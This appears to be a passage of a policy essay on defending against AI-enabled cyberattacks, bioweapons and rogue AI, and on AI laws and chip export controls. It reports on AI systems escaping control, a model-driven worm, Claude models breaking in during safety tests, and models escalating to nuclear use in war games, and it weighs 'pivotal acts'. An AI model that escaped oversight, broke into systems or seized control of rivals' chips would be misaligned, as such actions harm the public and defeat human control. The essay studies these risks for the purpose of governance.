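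Much of the delay comes from checking whether reported flaws are real. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spent hours on five flaws that Mythos had "confirmed" and found that only one was real, with low severity. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). KIberblick, which runs a small flaw-finding project, checks each finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports.

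Rushed software patches also do damage. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Emergency patches may go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. When a classified network at the US National Security Agency failed on 17 November, the director of national intelligence blamed the patching of flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language used by many websites.

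Other outages that month stopped flights across the United States and delayed bank payments, but their connection with AI is much less certain. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own. Starks (2026) reports in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* that officials told Congress they had seen no sign of attackers exploiting the rush to patch. So far, then, the outages look like an acceptable side effect of defence.

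Direct contests between AI attackers and defenders have been fairly even. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes 23 of them, in which defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws and attacking agents got an initial foothold through 28.3%. When defenders also had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Some attacks give the attacker a much larger advantage. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on malicious patches disguised as repairs, which found that attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending.

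### How long a lead do defenders need?

Early access protects people only if the repairs are in place before attackers get a similar model. Roughly, the defenders' lead must be longer than

n/r + u,

where n is the number of dangerous flaws, r is the number that defenders can find, check and fix per month, and u is the time users take to install the fixes.

Anthropic's open-source reports lead to about 90 patches a month. At that pace, patching the other 4,458 flaws listed on its dashboard would take four years. Defenders probably need a much shorter lead than that, because many of the listed flaws are minor or aren't real. Attackers are known to have used 1,363 of the 100,000 software flaws disclosed in 2026, but defenders can't reliably tell in advance which ones will be used. Companies repairing their own code are much quicker. They used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in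 three weeks, and at that rate the same backlog would take under seven weeks.

Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four to eight months. Kimi K3, which managed one complete attack on a simulated network, was released within about four months of Glasswing's start. A well-staffed company can do a lot in that time, but people who find a flaw customarily keep it secret for up to 90 days so that others can fix it, which alone would use up most of a four-month lead.

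Secrecy is also becoming less reliable. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports an argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack before the official announcement. A published patch is also a clue, and Google has found criminals using AI to work backwards from patches to the flaws they repair. Users who install updates late are therefore in more danger than before.

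Speeding up one part of the defence may not be enough. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which attackers multiply while a flaw stays open. Defenders in this model keep the damage finite only if they both discover and patch flaws faster than the attackers multiply. In one numerical example, AI speeds up both attackers and defenders, but discovery becomes the bottleneck despite faster patching, and the number of successful attacks grows without limit.

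A lead also protects only those who share in it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that a supplier or its government can withdraw it. Still, a properly repaired software flaw stays repaired, which favours defenders in the long run. The head of Britain's cyber security agency expects AI to make attacks easier and cheaper but thinks the eventual effect could be positive if suppliers use it well, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*.

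### Biological weapons

Protecting people against a new virus takes longer than updating software. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and in December regulators authorised the first vaccines to have passed large trials. Governments and vaccine funders have since set a target of cutting that time to 100 days. If infections double every five days, they would still double 20 times in 100 days, a roughly millionfold increase. Better AI could speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver the vaccine.

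Most of the defence therefore has to be ready before an attack. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a machine to make it. He also suggests background checks on staff in some biology laboratories, but expects such targeted measures to give only partial protection.

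The number of attackers matters more here than in software because a contagious disease needs to be released only once. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Share of attempts stopped | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

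Bostrom compares two worlds in which five semi-skilled people could build a weapon in a year. If the weapon is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a disease that can kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. A defence that stops most attempts could be adequate against the bombs but nearly useless against the disease.

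### AI systems acting on their own

An AI that has escaped its developer's control needs computers to run on, so people can fight it by switching those computers off. Defenders also start with most of the world's chips and can run many more copies of their own models. But an open-weight model can run on stolen hardware, where no company can disable it by cutting off an account. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a research demonstration of a worm (a program that spreads itself from computer to computer) that uses such a model to plan its attacks.

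Shutting down infected networks could also do serious harm. In November, a single network fault caused this kind of disruption on a small scale, grounding American flights for over four hours. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that society has to prepare for the harm its own emergency measures would cause and preserve the physical and institutional means of containing an AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that people could gradually lose the option of restricting AI by giving it powers in important systems that they later find too hard to take back.

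Defenders also have to decide how much freedom to give their AI. AISI and Britain's cyber security agency recommend using AI to automate some of the response to attacks, since people may be too slow. But dynomight's warning about restricted AIs applies here, since an AI that only answers questions or stays confined to a box couldn't stop an unrestricted opponent from acting. An effective defending AI would need broad powers, and the break-ins by Claude models during safety tests show that developers can't yet be sure how an AI will use such powers. Defending against this kind of threat therefore requires safety research at the leading companies first.

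### Is the world vulnerable by default?

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, or grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines Leo Szilard discovering that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard couldn't keep the secret for long, and governments couldn't get rid of those materials.

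Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing grave crimes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom thinks nobody can reasonably be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it's true.

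Bostrom argues that reducing the number of would-be destroyers helps surprisingly little. Suppose the number needed to devastate civilisation is unknown, and equally likely to fall in any of the six orders of magnitude between one person and a million. Halving the number of would-be destroyers reduces it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so it prevents devastation in about 5% of cases. The same arithmetic applies to a defence that stops half of all attacks. He thinks only extremely effective policing and global governance would offer general protection. As an illustration, he describes everyone wearing a monitored camera, which at $140 per person per year would cost less than 1% of world output. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable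 in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

Advocates of *resilience* put more effort into limiting the damage. In 2020 the computation to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As such costs fall, it becomes less practical to control who has a given ability. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) therefore ask what society can do if the ability spreads anyway. It can make harmful use harder or costlier, stop an attempt from succeeding, or limit the consequences if it succeeds. To protect power and water systems from attack, society might improve how it detects intruders, use AI in defence, and keep spare equipment and plans for rapid repair.

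*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) expects dangerous abilities to spread more gradually than in Bostrom's story, which would leave time to adapt. That is reasonable for software, where defenders have often, though not always, kept up. It is much less reassuring for biology, because a gradual spread of skill could still end with one group able to start a pandemic.

Resilience can also be possible but require too great a sacrifice. dynomight calculates that if Americans were spread evenly across the continental United States, the country's most powerful warhead would heavily damage an area containing only about 1,200 people. Civilisation could survive many such bombs this way, but it would have to give up its cities.

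### Stopping everyone else

If defence is too difficult, a leading developer might use its AI to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. People who worry about AI call this a *pivotal act*. The usual example is an AI that disables every rival's chips. One safe developer would then be enough to protect people, at least if it stayed safe.

Critics objected in 2026 that such plans treat governments as passive. To stop every other developer, a company would have to overrule the states that own, fund or protect those developers, including the nuclear powers. No government has a reason to allow this, and one that expected it might threaten to sabotage the project.

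American officials have already shown that they will interfere with leading AI companies. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House intervened in Anthropic's release of a model, although it had no specific legal authority to block the release. A former White House adviser called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Anthropic could in theory have refused, but it had good reason not to antagonise the government. The Pentagon also penalised the company merely for restricting how the armed forces could use Claude. A company that tried to disarm the world could expect a much harsher response, unless it had kept its ability secret or was already too powerful to stop.

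A government could attempt a pivotal act itself, but it would have to overpower other governments. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not use them to take control of the world. Casper cites this as evidence that even an enormous military advantage may not lead to domination. A much more capable AI might make domination easier because it could act precisely and without mass killing. But the American lead over China is now measured in months, and the gaps between the leading American companies are even smaller.

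Even if this protection worked, whoever controlled the only permitted AI could impose their will on everyone, and nobody could correct their mistakes. Fear of that outcome could also make the race to build that AI more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take fewer precautions the more they fear a rival winning.

A coalition of many governments could authorise such an act and hold the developer to account. That would reduce the danger of one-sided power, but it would also be governance by agreement, enforced with AI.

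### Could aligned AI solve the coordination problem?

One reader answered Casper's 2025 essay by arguing that powerful aligned AI would transform politics itself. The reader claimed that people could solve most coordination failures if they were smarter and more competent, so AI far more capable than people could overcome them honestly and without a takeover. Institutions would still face challenges, but today's challenges would be obsolete within a few decades.

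Safe AI could plausibly help where coordination fails because of ignorance or mistrust. It might produce convincing evidence of a danger, find a deal that no human negotiator had thought of, or invent better ways of checking that each side keeps its word.

But some coordination problems remain even when everybody understands them perfectly. The earlier example of two equally able developers, with enmity e = 0.5, became a prisoner's dilemma when racing had only a 20% chance of ending in disaster. An honest adviser would then correctly tell each developer to race. If both did, each could expect 0.60, instead of 0.75 from mutual restraint.

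An adviser might propose that the winner share the benefits. If that lowered e below 0.4, mutual restraint would become stable as long as each side trusted the other. But someone would still have to make the winner share, and each side would have to trust an adviser that its rival might have built. A deal also wouldn't attract people who want what others want to prevent, such as a terrorist group planning a massacre.

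Current models provide little evidence that AI advice will calm conflicts. *AI 157 burn the boats*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, describes simulated crises in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against each other. They used nuclear weapons, at least tactical ones, in 95% of the games and never surrendered. Human experts have been much less aggressive in similar simulations, although none have played this exact one. The models were only playing a game, and future systems may behave very differently, so the results are a reason not to rely on untested AI advice rather than a forecast.

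Timing is a more serious difficulty. AI Safety Fundamentals notes that developers may learn to build powerful AI well before anyone learns to build it safely, and that the ability may spread quickly during the delay. That period could be the most dangerous, because safe and highly capable AI would not yet exist to help prevent a catastrophe. Safety research could shorten the delay, which is a strong reason to do it, but somebody has to restrain the outside actors in the meantime.

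### What each approach requires

| Approach | Lead time | Cost of defence | Number of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | Weeks for well-staffed companies, perhaps years for neglected software | Low enough for volunteers and small organisations, including the cost of outages | Can be large if each successful attack does limited harm |
| Blocking biological attacks | Long enough to build the defences beforehand | Affordable for whole populations | Very small, unless almost every attempt fails |
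| Containing an AI acting on its own | Defenders stay ahead for as long as others can build or run dangerous systems | Shutdowns that society can survive | Few enough to contain before they spread |
| A pivotal act | Long enough to stop every rival, including states, before they respond | Includes the danger of unchecked power | Few rivals, all of them visible and within reach |
| AI-assisted coordination | Trusted advisers arrive before dangerous systems, with time left to negotiate | Each party gains more from the agreement than it gives up | Few enough to bargain with, and none determined to cause a catastrophe |

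A lead of four to eight months meets the first condition for well-maintained software, but it is far too short for biological defence or a pivotal act.

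## What can national law require of unwilling developers?

Anthropic can choose to wait 14 days, but it can't make its rivals wait. A government can. In the inequality b + sH > c, the cost c of a safety method consists of its direct cost, d, and the business that a developer loses to rivals who skip it. A law that binds every competitor in a market removes most of the lost business. It also adds a fine F, which the developer pays with probability q, the chance that the authorities detect a violation and prove it. The developer now complies if

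b + sH + qF > d.

This can hold even for a developer who thinks the harm H is imaginary, the type of developer that did the most damage in the race model. If developers expect the law to work, the careful ones can also trust their rivals enough to cooperate, as a stag hunt requires.

The benefit depends on how many developers the law reaches. If six of the ten developers in the example already use a method that halves their risk, a law that made two of the other four use it would lower the total risk only from 13.2% to 11.4%.

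### The rules in Europe, America and China

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test such a model, including by attacking it, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

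A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a recognised way to comply. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and they have to consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way. Mistral was able to sign without having published a safety framework. The code mainly requires companies to show their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

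The EU's AI Office could not punish anyone under the AI Act until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Office can now demand documents, access models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The Act also lets it order a developer to withdraw a model. The European Commission, however, calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice". Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

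California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when releasing it. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law firm ZwillGen notes that developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours in some cases, and may not silence employees who warn of a danger. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* points out that the legislature left out earlier proposals for a "kill switch" and outside audits.

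SB 53 makes companies' own promises enforceable, which gives outsiders something to check. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. But because the law does not set a minimum level of safety, a company can comply by promising less.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill passed in June 2025 would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York went further than California in one respect, because its financial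 regulator will have broad power to write additional rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

China regulates services more than models. Since August 2023, a company whose AI service could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register before offering it to the Chinese public. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. A standard accompanying the rule calls for companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for the service to answer at least 90% of a sample acceptably. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

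Chinese officials can therefore keep a product off the market, which neither California nor New York can do. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, they took action against more than 3,500 products. But the binding tests mostly cover political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, so a model could pass them and still help someone build a weapon.

| Law | Who it covers | Maximum fine | Can it stop a release? | Enforcement so far |
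|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and others that the Commission designates | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes | Talks with developers |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties starting at $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | No | A public complaint against OpenAI |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No | None until January 2027 |
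| China's AI service rules | Public services in China, whatever their size | Set by other laws, up to 5% of turnover for grave misuse of personal data | Yes | Action against thousands of products |

For a large company, the European fine is far larger than the Californian one. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could save $200 million by skipping a required safeguard, with a 50% chance of being caught. At the maximum European fine of $600 million, the expected cost of skipping it is $300 million, so complying is cheaper. The expected cost of a single Californian violation is $500,000, so the state would have to prove hundreds of violations to make complying cheaper. A large company may still comply to protect its reputation, but the law is meant for developers that care little about theirs.

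The thresholds create another gap because some models fall below them. Developers estimate the operations needed for training as roughly 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters (those in use at a time) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Newer models generally use more, but efficient training and distillation let developers reach a given ability with less. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold as having systemic risk, but SB 53 gives California's attorney general no such power.

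### Congress after the elections

The United States has no comparable federal law. The main proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July. It uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which regulators could raise but not lower.

The federal bill would require every developer above the threshold to report on new models and disclose critical incidents within 72 hours. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-ins by Claude models probably wouldn't qualify. The bill drops that condition. Developers that had earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI within three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit of whether they followed it. For the very largest developers, a government-licensed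 organisation would judge at least every six months whether the framework was good enough. Its assessment would include models that the company used only internally.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce halt the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A provisional order would take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. Courts could review it only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary made it final. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to ten years in prison.

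In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic's draft also requires outside evaluators but lets them certify themselves. One critic predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

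Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft set out ideas the company had advocated for months and didn't include everything it wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic was still working out whether newer ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing, could become law. Mowshowitz thinks it is a very bad sign that Anthropic offered such a weak text as a starting point.

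After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge between itself and the government. The FRONTIER Act also offers companies some protection, because its procedure would be the only lawful way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk. Deadlines, written reasons and eventual court review would replace improvised pressure from the White House. But 45 days is a long time to wait for a court if an order is mistaken or malicious. Anthropic's approach has a worse problem with open-weight models, since people could download copies while the case was still in court. A short emergency order with court review within days would address both concerns better than either text does.

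Both proposals would override state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models but leave states free to protect children. They would displace the laws in California and New York, as well as Illinois's SB 315, which differs from the other two in requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Supporters want companies to face a single national standard. In December 2025 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws and so avoid "50 discordant State" standards, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

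An earlier version of the federal bill would have overridden state law for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version has no time limit. Trading state law for federal law still looks favourable for safety, because the FRONTIER Act adds assessments and emergency powers that California and New York lack, and lets officials update what frameworks must contain. Anthropic's draft doesn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could strengthen the rules if they proved too weak. Anthropic has called its wording on state law "not precise enough" and said it will revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

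Neither proposal is close to becoming law in its present form. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that no AI bill cleared by committee that summer had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, and *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) argues that they can't wait until 2028 to act.

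Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, notes that Trump keeps his veto. The day after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought Democrats might have 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Even then, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Trump may not veto a bill, however. In June he signed an order that moved towards government oversight of the most powerful models, at least where national security is involved. Newsroom America (2026), in *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms*, reports Hashim's prediction that a bill on frontier models will pass early in 2027 and that Trump might sign it.

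### A foreign company publishes an unsafe model

Suppose a company in a country with no AI law trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It does no safety testing, publishes no report and uploads the weights to Hugging Face. It has no staff, offices or money in Europe, the United States or China.

The EU has the clearest claim, because making weights available for download there counts as putting the model on the market. The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some of its paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. Foreign developers of those models must also appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission could demand documents, test the model and order the developer to withdraw it. If the developer refused to comply, the Commission could fine it but would find little to seize.

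California's attorney general could sue over the missing report if a court accepted that the company had enough connection to the state. New York could do the same from January. If the company earned less than $500 million, neither state would require a safety framework from it. Courts in other countries generally refuse to collect a foreign government's fines, so a state that won its case might collect nothing. China could have network operators block a foreign service that broke its rules. A Chinese company that built a public chatbot on the model would have to register the chatbot.

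The FRONTIER Act would add an emergency order. It would bind the company, its affiliates and anyone who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with them, which might include Hugging Face. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, but this would not bind any more people. Someone who had already downloaded the weights and was altering them independently would not obviously be acting in concert with the company. The Secretary might need a separate order for each such person, and could issue one only if that person counted as a frontier developer.

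No authority could retrieve the copies. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Laws against hacking or making weapons would still apply to anyone using the model, but none of these AI rules makes it a crime to keep the weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change used more than a third of the original training computation, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

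Governments could still pressure hosting sites, cloud companies and businesses that build the model into products. That would make the model harder for most people to get and use, but it would barely affect a criminal group with its own chips.

The law has more influence over a company that wants foreign customers, and more before the company publishes a model's weights than afterwards. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 before releasing its weights, and a government with authority over the company could have stopped the release in that interval. China has such authority in practice, although its 2023 rules cover services for the Chinese public, not publishing weights for people abroad. The United States and Britain could only publish a warning.

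### Objections to regulation

Rules can keep developers from making useful products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that Europe's data protection law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave and halved the number of new ones. That law applies to almost every app, even those from small developers, while most of the duties in California and New York apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. The finding is therefore less worrying for those states' laws than for the EU's systemic-risk rules, which have no revenue threshold. Industry critics have also attacked what they call the "aggressive auditing regime" in the first version of the federal bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

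Companies might also move to avoid a country's rules. The journalist Casey Newton has warned, Newsroom America reports, that AI companies can shift data centres to other states or countries, "or even into space". Moving a data centre would do little to escape the European rules, which depend on where a company offers its model, so the company would also have to give up its European customers. It could more easily avoid rules on models it never releases, by training and using them in a country that doesn't regulate internal use.

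Another objection is that large companies write the rules to keep out small ones. But SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, and although Anthropic supported the bill, the California Assembly's analysis lists two industry groups as opposed and three more as opposed unless the legislature amended it. The leaked federal draft suggests a different danger, that an established company may be less interested in burdening its rivals than in keeping regulators from doing much to any company, including itself.

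The exemption for governments is harder to defend. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Legislators made these exemptions because they don't want to publish military secrets or let a civilian regulator halt a weapon during a war. They could address both concerns by giving a security-cleared body the power to inspect and stop military AI, but neither law creates such a body. A government that exempts its own armed forces also gives rival governments less reason to restrain theirs.

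## Can control of chips restrain developers beyond the law's reach?

The foreign company in the last example could ignore other countries' AI laws because it had no assets those countries could seize. But it still had to obtain chips. Training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations takes about 64,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months, and no country makes such chips entirely by itself. A government that controls part of the supply chain can therefore restrain developers who have no other reason to obey it.

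### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the case for governing AI through its hardware. A large training run is detectable because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning a seller can withhold them from a buyer, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Computing power is easy to measure, and a handful of companies dominate several steps in making the chips.

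Nvidia, an American company, usually designs the chip. TSMC in Taiwan prints the design onto silicon, using machines that draw very fine patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes those machines. The chip is then packaged with stacks of fast memory, nearly all from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, before other companies build it into servers. New factories take years to build, so a buyer who loses access to one of these suppliers can't quickly replace it. American export law covers many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, which gives the US government influence over factories in Taiwan.

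### How many chips does a model need?

A training run of C operations that lasts T seconds needs

N = C/(uT)

chips, where u is the number of useful operations that each chip performs per second. An H100 can in theory manage about 10¹⁵, but chips spend much of a run waiting for data and for each other, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is more realistic. Over 90 days, each chip then completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. The power figures below assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling.

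| Task | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Train with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days (threshold in California) | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| Train with 10²⁵ operations in 90 days (threshold in Europe) | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| Train with 10²⁴ operations in 90 days | 320 | 450 kilowatts |
| Run one copy of a trillion-parameter model, stored at four bits per parameter | 8 | 11 kilowatts |

Hiding 32,000 chips would be hard. They cost roughly a billion dollars and use as much electricity as nearly 40,000 American homes, so the seller and the power company would know about them. But 320 chips fit into 40 servers, which could sit unnoticed in an ordinary office building with a good power supply. An inspector would need sales records or a tip to find them. The single server in the last row would be even harder to find, and it is enough to run a large open-weight model that somebody else has trained.

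A fixed threshold also covers less over time. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If h is the halving time, a model that takes N₀ chips today will take

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(−t/h)

chips after a time t. At the central estimate, a job for 32,000 chips becomes a job for 320 in about 4.4 years. The range runs from 2.8 to 7.8 years, and faster chips would shorten all of these times. The estimate comes from models released up to 2023 and measures how well they predict text, so progress in hacking or biology may be quicker or slower.

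A regulator can respond by lowering the threshold, but the rules would then cover many more ordinary businesses. The FRONTIER Act would allow only increases, although tracking a fixed level of danger would require lowering the threshold. Large developers also benefit from efficiency, so they will usually reach a new ability first, which gives everyone else some warning before it becomes cheap.

### American export controls in late 2026

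The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In December 2025, Donald Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 and more memory. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) describes licensing records that a House of Representatives committee later released. From December to May, the Commerce Department approved sales of 879,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, about a quarter of the number requested. Those chips would be enough for 27 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

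Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relays a report that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, pushed staff to approve H200 licences, sometimes over other agencies' objections. About 31% of the approved chips were for four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD.

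Far fewer chips actually reached China. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "very few" shipments. Several large Chinese internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping them to China. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than nine months on 10,000 chips. China itself imposed some of the obstacles. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing was deciding on imports case by case, and that companies had to keep most of their American-approved allowance outside the mainland.

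Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) recalls an American congressman's complaint that controls on physical exports didn't cover access through the cloud. The Commerce Department changed this on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres that already had them must get a licence by mid-February.

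"Significant" means more than 12 million units of a performance measure used in export law, or about 760 H100s. With that many chips, 10²⁶ operations would take over ten years, but 10²⁴ would take 38 days. The rule therefore targets frontier training and leaves smaller projects unrestricted. Data centres that are networked to work as one are counted together, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a large training run between them. But separate data centres could each run copies of a finished model without being networked.

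The same rule requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence rules.

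Congress may go further. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House's final version of the annual defence bill contains three export control measures. The AI Overwatch Act aims to stop, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's newer Blackwell line. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to check where their chips are, and the Match Act targets chipmaking equipment. Nvidia, with White House support, had kept a similar measure out of the previous year's bill.

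### Smuggling and Chinese chips

Some chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled there in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In March 2026, according to NBC News, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion in AI chips to China. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of a server, that would be about 62,000 chips, nearly enough for two runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

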